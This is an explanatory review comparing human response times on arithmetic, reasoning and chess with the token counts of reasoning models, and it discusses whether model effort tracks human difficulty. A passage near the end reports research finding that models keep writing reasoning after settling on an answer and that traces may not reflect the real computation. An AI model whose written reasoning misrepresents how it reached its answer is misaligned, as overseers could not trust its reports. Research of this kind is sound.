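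Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. People could again tell whether they knew an answer much faster than they could produce it. Successful retrievals and calculations began to differ 180 to 280 milliseconds after the sum appeared, which is early enough to be consistent with a quick check of familiarity. However, the main analysis covered only 19 of the 35 participants, because nine never retrieved a correct answer in time and seven others were excluded for equipment problems. The session also included only 16 sums with the operator swapped, too few for the recordings to be useful. The replication supports the speed of the judgment and its link with repetition, but not the most telling part of the 1992 result.

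### Unfamiliar questions that get less thought

In the arithmetic experiments, people spend more time on an unfamiliar sum because they can always calculate the answer. They cannot work out the answer to a general knowledge question, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, by reasoning.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first when people judge whether they know an answer. If the terms of a question seem familiar enough, people search their memory, and what comes to mind then strengthens or weakens their sense that they know the answer. If the terms seem unfamiliar, they hardly search. People would then spend less time thinking about unfamiliar questions. For example, a person might spend ten seconds on a question about a film they have half forgotten and immediately dismiss one about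 medieval Georgian poetry.

Experimenters can also create this sense of knowing by showing people words from a question beforehand. AFT's *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't* describes an experiment in which Reder showed people words such as "golf" and "par" in an earlier task. When a trivia question then asked for the term for one under par, they tended to say they knew it, whether or not they did. In two experiments in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people learn pairs of words. Seeing the first word of a pair beforehand made people more confident that they would later recognize the second, but didn't help them recall it. Producing the second word themselves during learning improved their recall without raising their confidence about the words they missed. In a third experiment, which used general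 knowledge questions, exposure to the answers also raised confidence, so the two effects aren't completely separate.

So whether people spend more or less time on new items depends on what they can do when memory fails. They slow down if they have a procedure to use, as in Logan's task, but may stop sooner if they don't.

### How right the first answer feels

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents. At that price, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

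Anyone who can add can check this in a few seconds, so the puzzle is why people don't. Thompson (2018) explains that theories of fast and slow thinking usually assume that quick, automatic processes supply a default answer, which stands unless slower processes change it. In 2011 Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook proposed that whether people reconsider the first answer depends on a feeling of rightness, which is how right that answer seems when it comes to mind.

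In one experiment, people answered each problem twice. They gave the first answer that occurred to them and rated how right it felt, then took as long as they liked to think and answer again. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, review the results of this and later experiments. People spent little time reconsidering first answers that felt right and rarely changed them, but they spent longer on answers that felt doubtful and changed those more often.

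How right an answer feels depends heavily on how quickly it comes to mind. Ackerman and Thompson report that quick answers feel right whether or not they are. Experimenters can alter the feeling by varying the delay between an anagram and a proposed solution, so the link is not just a correlation. Familiar problems usually bring an answer to mind quickly, so they usually get little further thought.

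The wording of a problem can be enough to change how long people think about it. Take the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and four cards showing A, K, 3 and 7. To test the rule, you have to turn over the A and the 7. Turning over the 3 is pointless, because nothing on its back could break the rule. Many people pick the A and the 3 because the rule mentions them. When 104 people judged cards one at a time in a task of this type, they chose the cards named in the rule more quickly, felt more sure about them and spent less time rethinking them, even though being named in the rule doesn't make a card relevant to the test.

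Still, people do notice the structure of a problem. In another experiment, 103 people solved problems in which the obvious answer either agreed or conflicted with the correct one. A typical conflict problem describes someone who sounds like an engineer but comes from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers. People's first answers felt less right to them when there was a conflict. This difference was bigger in people with more cognitive capacity, so how much someone slows down for a real difficulty depends partly on that capacity.

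It is less clear what starts the slower thinking. If people need slow thinking to detect that a quick answer is doubtful, then slow thinking must start before the doubt that is supposed to trigger it. Wim De Neys reviews the existing accounts of this switch in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* and finds them inadequate. A feeling of rightness avoids the circularity if it comes from a cue that doesn't require slow thinking, such as how quickly the answer came to mind, but the feeling is then only as reliable as that cue.

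### Settling for less as time passes

A feeling about the first answer may explain why someone starts to think again, but not when they stop. The simplest stopping rule would be to keep thinking until confidence reaches a fixed level, say 80%. A person who followed it would be at least 80% sure of every answer but would take longer on harder problems.

The longer people spend on a problem, the less confident they tend to be in their final answer. *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013) explains this pattern with the diminishing criterion model, and a fuller article followed in 2014. In the model, people start with a high standard and lower it over time. They also have a maximum time they are willing to spend.

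Suppose someone will answer at once if they are 90% sure, but lowers this standard by ten percentage points every 15 seconds and gives up after 90 seconds. After *t* seconds the standard is

90 − (10/15)·*t*.

If an answer comes to mind immediately and feels 90% certain, people give it. If their best idea never feels more than 50% certain, they give it after 60 seconds, when the standard has fallen to 50%, even though the extra minute may not have improved it. Under the fixed 80% rule, they would never have given it.

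Experimenters follow the process by asking people every few seconds how confident they are. According to Ackerman and Thompson, the first rating predicts the total time well, and confidence tends to rise as people work. Yet some people give answers in which they are only 20% confident, even when they could say "I don't know". That is hard to justify if their only aim is to avoid wrong answers, but they may feel that a bad answer is better than having nothing to show for a minute's work. In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov also apply the model to web searches and note that, unusually, it predicts a curved rather than straight-line relation between confidence and time. Ackerman's *It's Time to Opt Out* (2026) examines how people regulate their time when they are uncertain and can decline to answer.

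The falling standard has something in common with the value of computation, since a solver who is still unsure after a minute has some evidence that another minute won't help. The falling standard also makes time spent an imperfect measure of difficulty, because two people with the same ideas and the same confidence will take different times if one lowers the standard faster.

People don't give the most time to whatever seems hardest. Undorf (2017) reanalysed data on how long people studied items they had to memorize. Study time was about the same for all the items people felt least sure of learning, and fell only as they felt surer. Ackerman and Thompson describe a similar reluctance to work on problems that seem unlikely to yield a solution, but add that people can be poor at spotting unsolvable problems and waste time on them. They also note that many experiments don't let people give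 up. Those experiments will tend to make people look more persistent than they are.

### When a familiar method gets in the way

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 how quickly people can acquire a habit that stops them from looking for a better method. His problems involved three jars and an unlimited supply of water. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and you need exactly 100, you can fill B, pour off enough to fill A, which leaves 106, and then fill C from B twice, which leaves 100. The method is B − A − 2C.

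After practising on several problems that all needed the same method, people had to measure 20 units using jars that held 23, 49 and 3. They could use the practised method, filling the 49-unit jar and pouring off 23 units once and 3 units twice, but it was much easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while people who had skipped them almost always found the short one.

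That mistake does little harm, because the long method still gives the right amount, and checking every problem for a shortcut would take time too. Failures on another problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, are harder to excuse. The practised method gives 42, which is wrong, and 28 − 3 gives the answer. Many of the practised group failed to solve this easy problem because it looked familiar. Luchins got some of them to see the shorter solutions by having them write "Don't be blind" on their papers, but this didn't work for everyone.

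Luchins was mainly interested in which method people used, not how long they took. A person might fall into the trap by answering too fast, or might think for a long time without considering anything new. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet investigated this by tracking the eye movements of expert chess players as they looked for the shortest win in a position that contained two wins. One took five moves and used a famous pattern called smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves.

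The experts found the well-known smothered mate and said they kept looking for a faster win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the experimenters changed the position slightly so that the smothered mate no longer worked, comparable players found the faster win. The experts therefore had the skill to find it, but their first idea had directed their attention away from it.

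So people can slow down, believe they are reconsidering, and still be going over the same idea. Researchers who measure thinking by response time would count this as extra thought. The language models that reused steps from the original versions of altered puzzles may have had a similar problem.

### How well a familiar look predicts a known answer

All these tricks make a usually reliable cue misleading. Outside the laboratory, someone who recognizes a sum has usually worked it out before, and an answer that comes to mind at once is often right. When experimenters left most of the problems unaltered, people were good at judging quickly whether they knew the answer. Psychologists measure this ability with *d*′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell known answers from unknown ones and rises as they get better at it. Schunn and colleagues found an average of about 2, and Paynter and colleagues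 found 2.17. Someone with a *d*′ of 2 and no bias towards either choice would choose to retrieve the answer for 84% of the problems they know and 16% of those they don't.

It is much harder to say whether people slow down for a method that is new to them, because nearly all of these experiments used methods they already knew. The sharp operation is a partial exception, since nobody had met it before the experiment. People got 87% of the sharp problems right by calculation, compared with 90% for multiplication, so the two were about equally difficult. When they calculated a correct answer, they took an average of 7.2 seconds for sharp and 7.8 for multiplication. In the experiment by Paynter and colleagues, sharp was quicker by 1.7 seconds. A new method evidently doesn't have to take longer than an old one of similar difficulty. But the experimenters had told people exactly what to do and given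 them practice problems first, so people didn't have to discover the method, as they do with the cut chessboard, and discovering it might be what takes the time.

Puzzles in intelligence tests come closer to unfamiliar problems, since people have to find the rules themselves. von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, tracked the eyes of 300 people as they worked out which of eight figures completed a pattern. Most such tests get steadily harder, so the effects of experience and difficulty can't be separated, but this one mixed easy and hard puzzles. People differed more in how their behaviour changed over the course of the test than in how it changed with difficulty, possibly because some learn the kinds of rules faster than others. However, the study measured how people divided their time between the pattern and the possible answers,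 for instance how often they looked back and forth, and not how long they thought in total. A direct test would give half the people practice with the method and the other half practice with the look of the problem, then time both groups on puzzles of equal measured difficulty.

On current evidence, people seem to slow down mainly when no answer comes to mind quickly and confidently. This often happens with new problems, but it also happens when people have forgotten what they knew. They may not slow down on a changed problem if it still looks familiar. They also give up early when success looks unlikely. A reasoning model may therefore be using its time badly, but much as people do, if it responds to how a problem looks or writes no more for the hardest problems than for fairly hard ones.

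## Chess records: how players spend their clock

In chess with a clock, thinking longer about one move leaves less time for later moves, whereas in most laboratory experiments extra time spent on one problem doesn't reduce the time available for others. Lichess publishes the clock times from its online games, and chess programs now play far better than any human. Researchers can therefore estimate both how much a player stood to gain by thinking about a move and how much using that time hurt the player's chances in the rest of the game.

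Russek and colleagues used 12.49 million of these games, containing 519 million moves, to test whether people think longer when thought is worth more. The time limits ranged from one minute per player to half an hour. For each position, the researchers ran the program Stockfish at two depths. A depth-1 search judges the position after each possible move without looking any further, and stands in for a player's first impression. A depth-15 search looks 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and the researchers treated its verdict as the truth. The benefit of thinking is then

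Δ*U* = *U*(best move) − *U*(first-impression move),

where *U* is the chance of winning according to the deep search, ignoring the clock.

In one of the paper's examples, the first impression is that Black should capture a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that this leaves Black's king open to an attack that starts with a rook sacrifice and ends in checkmate, so Δ*U* is large. When the first impression and the deep search lead to the same move, Δ*U* is zero.

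Players thought longer when Δ*U* was larger, under every time limit. As Δ*U* rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. These increases are large compared with the average time per move on the same site, which *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) puts at 1.6 seconds in one-minute games and 10.3 seconds in ten-minute games.

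The link was modestly stronger in players with higher ratings. This could be because Stockfish's initial evaluations resemble those of strong players, so the researchers repeated the analysis with initial evaluations from a program that imitates weaker players, and they found the same result.

### What the player could know in advance

Δ*U* depends on what the deep search finds, which a player can't know in advance, so the researchers also calculated an expected benefit, much as in the two-option example. They took the five moves that looked best at first and modelled the value of each as a normal distribution centred on the first impression. Its standard deviation was the difference between the shallow and deep evaluations.

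Suppose move A seems to offer a 60% chance of winning and move B 55%, and the deep search then gives 65% for A and 45% for B. A is the better choice both before and after the search, so Δ*U* is zero. But if the two estimates have standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points, the expected gain from thinking is 2.4 points, because B might have turned out to be better.

The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than Δ*U* did. Even where Δ*U* was zero, players took longer when the expected benefit was higher. So they seem to respond to doubt about their first choice, even when that choice proves correct. The measure still uses some information that players don't have, since the deep search determines how uncertain each first impression is. The researchers assume that players have a fair idea of how far to trust their first impressions, but don't explain how they might form it.

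To estimate the cost of time, the researchers counted how often players won from each combination of time left, *T*, and position, *U*. This gives a winning rate *V*(*T*, *U*). Spending Δ*t* seconds to improve the position by Δ*U* is worthwhile if

*V*(*T* − Δ*t*, *U* + Δ*U*) ≥ *V*(*T*, *U*).

Each extra second of thinking hurt a player more the longer they had already spent on the move, and more when they had little time left. A player should therefore think longer when there is more to gain, but each further increase in the benefit should add less time than the one before. Players' thinking times followed this pattern, although the researchers had not used those times to estimate how much each second hurt.

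The researchers note that the pattern could have another explanation, since response times in many tasks rise by less and less as the options become more numerous or difficult. Players departed from the ideal policy in one respect. They should have moved faster and faster as their time ran down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game and fast at the start and end. The researchers suspect that people decide on their opening moves beforehand.

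### Why slower moves are worse

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) found that professional players' slower moves tended to be worse, the opposite of what might be expected if players think longer when it helps. They analysed more than 215,000 moves from in-person tournaments and checked whether each one matched Stockfish's top choice. They compared moves by the same player in the same game and adjusted for the time left, the gap between the best and second-best moves, and the number of positions Stockfish had to examine to search to a fixed depth.

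After these adjustments, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 1.8-percentage-point lower chance of finding the best move in classical games, where players have at least two hours each. In rapid games, typically with 15 minutes each, the drop was 10.8 points per minute. In blitz, typically with three minutes each, it was about 9 points for every ten seconds. The chance fell steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so a few obvious replies can't explain the decline.

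Slow moves can be less accurate than fast ones even when thinking improves them. Suppose a player sees a good move at once in half of all positions, plays it within a minute and is right 80% of the time. In the other half, the player sees no convincing move at first, and would be right 40% of the time after one minute and 55% after five, so takes five. The slow moves are then 25 percentage points less accurate than the fast ones, even though the extra thought made them 15 points more accurate.

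This is a selection effect. Players decide when to stop, and they stop early when the answer is clear, so a long think often happens in a position that is hard for that player. Sunde and colleagues connect this effect to a version of the evidence-accumulation model from the dot task in which people don't know beforehand how far apart the options are. Someone who has thought for a long time without finding a clear favourite has reason to suspect the options are close, and may settle for weaker evidence. Ackerman's falling standard would produce a similar pattern.

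This explanation works only if some positions are harder for people than the adjustments allow for, and there is independent evidence that some are. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examined positions that a chess engine rates as equal but in which one side does worse in practice. Players on that side thought 67% longer than players on the favoured side, after adjustment for time limits and move number.

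World championship games show the difference between moving fast by choice and moving fast under time pressure. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) studied 11 title matches in which players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. Moves that took under a minute generally lost less on average than slower ones, but fast moves became much worse in the last five moves before the deadline. The slowest moves contained the most errors, but those errors were the smallest, possibly because the extra thought prevented bigger mistakes.

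To measure the effect of extra thinking time, researchers need that time to vary for reasons other than the position. Howard compared moves by the same players at the same turn in three-minute and five-minute games. Players took about 1.7 seconds longer per move in the five-minute games, and each extra second improved the move by about 0.03 pawns, the unit in which chess programs measure an advantage. Within either type of game, each extra second was associated with a move 0.02 to 0.04 pawns worse.

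In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues compared how players with different time limits handled the same positions. They chose two positions that come up often in online games and collected more than 12,000 moves from each. In one, deeper search doesn't change the preferred move, and in the other it adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of winning. Players with longer time limits thought for longer, especially in the second position, and found better moves only in that position. The study covers only two positions, and people who choose slow games may differ from people who choose fast ones. Still, the result supports the view that more time helps when deeper search can find a better move.

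Players can also waste time, as the experts did when their eyes kept returning to the smothered mate. The same selection effect can make a reasoning model's longer traces look harmful, even when researchers compare several attempts at the same problem.

### Whether players think for too long

Howard tested whether players stop thinking at the right time, using games with limits from 15 seconds to 15 minutes. If a player divides time ideally, the last second spent on a move should help as much as saving it for later moves would. Howard estimated the value of saved time from how winning rates fall with less time on the clock. To estimate the benefit of thinking longer, Howard matched moves by the same player, at the same turn and with a similar Stockfish evaluation, in games with the next shorter or longer limit.

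The first few seconds of thought help more than later ones, so a comparison with a faster game overstates the value of the last second. If even this overestimate is smaller than the harm from losing a second on the clock, the player is thinking for too long. In one-minute games, an extra second of thought raised the chance of winning by at most 1.1 points through better moves, but lowered it by 1.7 points through lost time. In 30-second games, the figures were 2.8 and 4.3. Comparisons with slower games would have revealed players who thought too little, but they showed no significant sign of this.

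Howard's rough estimate is that players thought about 40% too long in 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games. The last second of thought helped them about half as much as losing that second from their clock hurt them. Across the time limits, the benefit of the last second fell roughly with the square of the time players took, so it would halve if they took √2, or about 1.4, times as long. The evidence for five-minute games is weaker because it doesn't survive a correction for the number of tests.

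The error was concentrated among weaker players and in the later stages of games, when little time was left. Howard couldn't detect it in the strongest players under any time limit. Weaker players did speed up in faster games, but not enough. Lichess beeps and turns the clock red when time is low, at ten seconds in one-minute games. After this warning, players moved faster and made bigger mistakes. Howard argues that trading accuracy for speed was probably a good choice, though players may have overcorrected.

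The result relies on matching positions by Stockfish's evaluation, which may not reflect how hard a position is for people. Howard got similar results after adjusting for the number of pieces on the board and for whether the opponent had just captured a piece or given check.

### The first move out of the book

None of these measures shows how unfamiliar a position is to the player. Δ*U* is the same for everyone who reaches a position, whatever they have studied. A player who has memorized an opening trap can avoid it instantly, even if Δ*U* is high because the natural-looking move loses. A position can also be new to a player but require no thought because only one move is legal. Players have never seen most of the exact positions they reach in the middle of a game, but they can still use methods they have practised for years.

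The opening is a better test. Players memorize long sequences of good opening moves, known as theory, but the game eventually leaves what they know. The new position may be only one move away from a familiar one, but they have no memorized reply to it. This is roughly what happened to Logan's participants when the letters changed.

Unfortunately, researchers usually discard the moves where this happens. Russek and colleagues start at White's eighth move, and Sunde and colleagues drop each player's first 15, because players often make these moves from memory. For amateurs, the change can come early. *When does a Lichess player experience a new move on average?*, a hobbyist's analysis of 207 games, found that players reached a position they hadn't seen in their own past games after an average of 5.7 moves each.

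Game records give some indirect evidence that players slow down when they run out of memorized moves. In the world championship games, 57% of the first five moves took less than a minute, compared with 13% of moves 16 to 20, and moves 11 to 20 took more than six minutes on average. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that online blitz players tend to think longer when the best moves are close in value, except in the opening, where they move quickly even when many moves are about equally good. The paper attributes this exception to memory. But the position has usually become more complicated by move 15, so the end of memorized theory can't alone explain the later slowdown.

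Sunde and colleagues found that players think longer after a surprising move by the opponent, which is slightly more relevant to unfamiliar problems. But their indicators of surprise include the quality of the opponent's move, and a surprisingly bad move gives the player something to exploit as well as something new to understand.

No study seems to have timed the first move after theory ends and compared it with equally difficult moves in familiar positions. *How long is an opening?*, another hobbyist's analysis, uses move times to decide where the opening ends, assuming that players then take more than five seconds, so it can't test that assumption. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* locates the departure from theory without using move times, but uses it to estimate how much players have memorized. The chess publisher Quality Chess advises players to slow down on the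 first move after theory, calling it "often a big trap", which suggests that they don't always do so.

A proper test would time the opponent's reply to a move that deliberately leaves opening theory, because the player who made the move may have prepared it at home and played it at once. Online records would show whether the opponent had reached the position before, but not whether they had studied it in a book. Even then, a slow reply would show only what people do without a memorized answer, which is different from lacking a known method for finding one.

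## Human response times set beside model token counts

Researchers can give people and reasoning models the same problems and compare people's response times with the number of tokens the models generate. The MIT neuroscientists Andrea Gregor de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko did this with colleagues in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in *PNAS* in November 2025. They used seven kinds of problem. Two were arithmetic, with sums written in digits or in words, and two were logic, including syllogisms. The fifth kind was about relations, such as whether Ann is taller than Cy if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy. The last two were intuitive judgments about causes and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a transformation from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

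The main model was DeepSeek-R1. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, within one kind of problem, the model's token counts correlated with people's response times at an average of *r* = 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Across the seven kinds of problem, the average token count and average response time correlated at 0.97. According to MIT News, arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and the ARC puzzles took the most.

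The 0.97 correlation is higher but less informative. It rests on seven points, and people take so much longer on a grid puzzle than on a sum that a model's token counts only have to be roughly proportional to their times. A model that wrote 200 tokens for every sum, 600 for every syllogism and 5,000 for every ARC puzzle could match people's averages almost perfectly without writing any more for the hardest sums than for the easiest. The 0.57 correlation is better evidence that the model responds to individual problems.

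Training a model to reason explains only part of the match. The ordinary language model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1 had an average within-task correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. That part of the match may not involve any decision about how long to think, just as well-hidden keys take longer to find without anyone deciding how long to look.

### Taking out the time spent reading

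Question length alone could produce some of this correlation between human times and token counts. Suppose length correlates at 0.67 with human time, as it did in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, and at 0.6 with token counts. Times and token counts will then correlate at 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 even if they have nothing else in common.

The 120 participants in that study each read 40 of 160 very short stories with the middle missing, and picked the better of two explanations. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers end up having to make something seem like part of the act. Either Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. (It was the phone.)

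The study used this task because the form of a problem reveals little about its difficulty. Some types of syllogism are known to be hard, and a model could learn to write more whenever it sees one, without searching any harder for the answer. Two explanations of nearly equal length don't provide that cue, though a model might still react to something else in the wording.

After controlling for question length, all seven reasoning models still wrote more about the stories that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The correlation was 0.33 for R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it is based on, a difference small enough to be chance. People's average times are noisy, so no predictor could match them perfectly. The best model accounted for about 35% of the variation that a perfect predictor could have explained.

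Model token counts are noisy too. In the abductive study, averaging 25 runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20b raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. This suggests that De Varda and colleagues' within-task figures may be too low.

### Judgments with no correct answer

These studies mostly recorded which problems took people longest. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, deliberately made some choices harder. The 1,854 participants each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts differed in the slur they contained, if any, and in details such as topic, author and replies. If one post contains a racist slur and the other contains no insult, the choice is easy. If both contain the same slur, people have to find some other reason to choose.

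People took 31% longer when the slurs in the two posts matched. The six models Davidson tested wrote more tokens in these cases, from 51% more for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B. Reading time can't explain the difference, because the posts were similar in length and the pairs were drawn at random. Davidson also had raters read 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. The summaries mentioned the topic of the posts in 95% of cases when the slurs matched and 78% when they differed, as one would expect if the model turned to secondary details when it couldn't use the slurs to tell the posts apart.

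For single decisions, though, response times and token counts correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. Each response time came from one person on one occasion and depended on how fast that person read and whether they were paying attention. Davidson estimates that even a predictor that captured the separate effect of every feature varied in the experiment would have reached only about 0.26. Averaging over all the pairs with the same combination of slurs raised the correlation to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same size didn't raise it, so the increase came from real differences between kinds of pair. A similar effect presumably helps explain why de Varda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across them.

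Five of the six models also tended to write either a short trace or a long one, with fewer in between, while the distribution of people's times had a single peak. The models' pattern could reflect a switch between fast and slow thinking, but Davidson points out that a single process could also produce it when given a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

### Do longer traces change the answer?

A reasoning trace can be longer on harder problems without helping to solve them. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested this with gpt-oss-120b on six of the original seven tasks. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six when they varied the effort setting or removed the trace altogether. They also compared one-digit and two-digit sums. People took longer over the two-digit ones, but the model wrote about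 the same amount for both.

Vankov and colleagues suspect that developers train models on hard problems paired with long worked solutions and easy problems paired with short ones. A model might then reproduce the usual length for each type of problem without responding to difficulty.

De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that trace length follows several aspects of a problem's complexity. Davidson adds that many reasoning models, including R1, learn from rewards for correct answers as well as by imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write longer responses without any worked solutions to copy, so imitation alone is unlikely to be the full explanation. But the reply doesn't rule out habit, because rewards can also teach a model to write a lot about certain types of problem.

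The argument from accuracy also has a gap, because response times can follow difficulty even when more time wouldn't improve accuracy. Suppose a student spends 5 seconds on easy sums and 20 on hard ones, and gets them all right. Halving those times might not lower the score, and doubling them couldn't raise it. Testing whether longer traces help requires problems that the model sometimes fails.

The abductive study compared gpt-oss-20b's accuracy at high and low effort. Overall accuracy was 86.3% at high effort and 82.5% at low effort, which looks like the small effect Vankov and colleagues describe. However, on the third of stories that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2% with high effort, while on the easiest third it did not improve. This is only one model and 52 stories, but it shows that a small average gain can include a much larger gain on the stories people find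 hardest.

The no-trace condition raises a harder objection to comparing token counts with response times. If gpt-oss-120b does nearly as well on five tasks without writing a trace, the trace added little useful computation on those tasks, whatever its length tracked. People presumably would have scored lower without their thinking time. So the model and the people may have spent their effort on the same problems, even though only the people needed to.

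### What the effort setting leaves unchanged

Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks, leaving out ARC. They considered whether more reasoning might bring a model closer to people, or whether medium effort might be closest because low effort makes a model underthink and high effort makes it overthink. They found neither. The average within-task correlation was just over 0.5 at every setting, and the correlation across the six tasks stayed at about 0.89.

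This result is weaker than it sounds because the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces. In arithmetic, they were about as long at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang had said beforehand that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. They still treat that failure as a finding. In their interpretation, the setting limits how much the model may write, and training has already determined how it divides its text among problems.

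Doubling the length of every trace wouldn't have affected the correlation either. Hu and Wang correlate logarithms, and log(2*C*) = log 2 + log *C*, so every value would shift by the same amount. Only an uneven change could affect it, such as doubling only the traces for hard problems. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as probable if effort made no difference as if it did, which slightly favors no difference.

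Their arithmetic results bear more directly on the objection. They compared four pairs of problem types: addition and subtraction, sums without and with carrying, problems with two numbers and with three, and problems with one-digit and two-digit numbers. Across two formats, two models and three effort settings, this gave 48 comparisons. The models wrote more for the harder type in 47 of them, and people took longer on the harder type in all four pairs. The exception was gpt-oss-20b at high effort, which showed a difference close to zero between one-digit and two-digit sums written in words.

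Hu and Wang's result and Vankov and colleagues' finding of similar counts for one-digit and two-digit sums can both hold, because Hu and Wang counted the direction of differences, not their size. A rise from 40 tokens to 42 would count as a success for Hu and Wang and as "similar" for Vankov and colleagues. Hu and Wang also had 84 sums in each format, whereas Vankov and colleagues' comparison used 12. The 48 comparisons are not fully independent evidence, since effort barely changed the arithmetic traces, so the three settings nearly repeat the same measurement, and the two models are closely related.

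The two papers mostly agree on the facts. Both report that the effort setting makes little difference to accuracy on these tasks, and both attribute the link between problems and output lengths to training. Vankov and colleagues call the result a learned pattern of output. Hu and Wang call it a compiled sense of difficulty and compare it to a practised human skill, citing Logan's work on automatic arithmetic. Hu and Wang can also point out that the match weakens sharply in models trained only to imitate another model's traces.

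On problems like those in training, a learned pattern that distinguishes sums with carrying from sums without it is not very different from a sense of difficulty. The two would differ on a truly novel problem. A stored link between problem types and token counts wouldn't cover a new type, so the model would have to rely on whichever familiar type the problem resembled.

### Does the text record the computation?

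Earlier in 2026, Yueqing Hu had raised a different objection in a letter to *PNAS*. The text a model generates becomes part of its input, so that text can steer the model towards an answer without describing how the model reached it. Hu called this performative scaffolding. If reasoning traces work this way, their length might not measure thinking at all.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can reflect how much thinking a problem required, even if the trace doesn't record that thinking faithfully. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably takes place in some abstract form.

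A model makes one pass through its network for each token it generates, so the token count measures how many passes it made. It doesn't show how many of those passes were needed to reach the answer.

*Reasoning Theater*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports that models kept writing out reasoning after they had settled on an answer. Goodfire detected this with probes, small programs trained to read a model's likely answer from its internal activity. Stopping the reasoning once the model had settled on an answer saved up to 68% of the tokens and reduced accuracy only slightly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

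Text that a model writes after settling on its answer wouldn't distort a comparison with people if it took up the same share of every trace, because the traces' relative lengths would stay the same. But Goodfire found that how often it occurs depends on the task's difficulty. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens about an easy problem but settles on its answer after 100, and writes 1,500 about a hard one but settles after 1,200. The full traces correctly rank the hard problem as more demanding, but they make it look three times as demanding, rather than the twelve times suggested by the tokens written before the model settles.

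Hu and Wang argue that text written purely for show would follow difficulty only loosely, or through crude cues such as the length of the question. They think the arithmetic contrasts are too fine to be explained this way. For example, carrying reliably slowed people down for sums in digits but not for sums in words, and gpt-oss-120b reliably wrote more when sums in digits required carrying. This evidence is modest, because for the two models together the effect of carrying with digits fell short of the usual threshold for significance, and finding a reliable effect in only one format doesn't establish that the formats differ.

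### Thinking that leaves no tokens

A person's response time includes everything that happens before the answer, whether or not they say any of it aloud, while a model's token count leaves out the work done within each forward pass. A problem that a model can solve in a single pass therefore needs no reasoning tokens, even if a weaker model would need many.

Vankov and colleagues' results without a reasoning trace suggest that models can already solve many of the problems in these comparisons without writing anything down. Volunteers must be able to solve the problems in seconds or minutes, so these will be among the first that a model can solve this way.

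Suppose one model writes 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens about three problems that take people 5, 15 and 60 seconds. A stronger model might solve the first two with little written reasoning and write 20, 20 and 900 tokens. The hardest problem still has the highest count, but the other two now have the same count, although people take three times as long on the second as on the first. The stronger model would match human response times less closely only because it had improved. A fall in token counts from one model to the next could likewise mean that the new model thinks less, or that it does more of its thinking without writing it out. Token counts remain most useful for comparing problems within one model, when the problems are hard enough that it has to write out its reasoning.

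Even then, two traces of equal length may not stand for the same kind of work. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, followed the internal state of models as they wrote. The state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and each new token moves it. They measured how directly it travelled:

directness = (straight-line distance from start to finish) / (length of the path taken).

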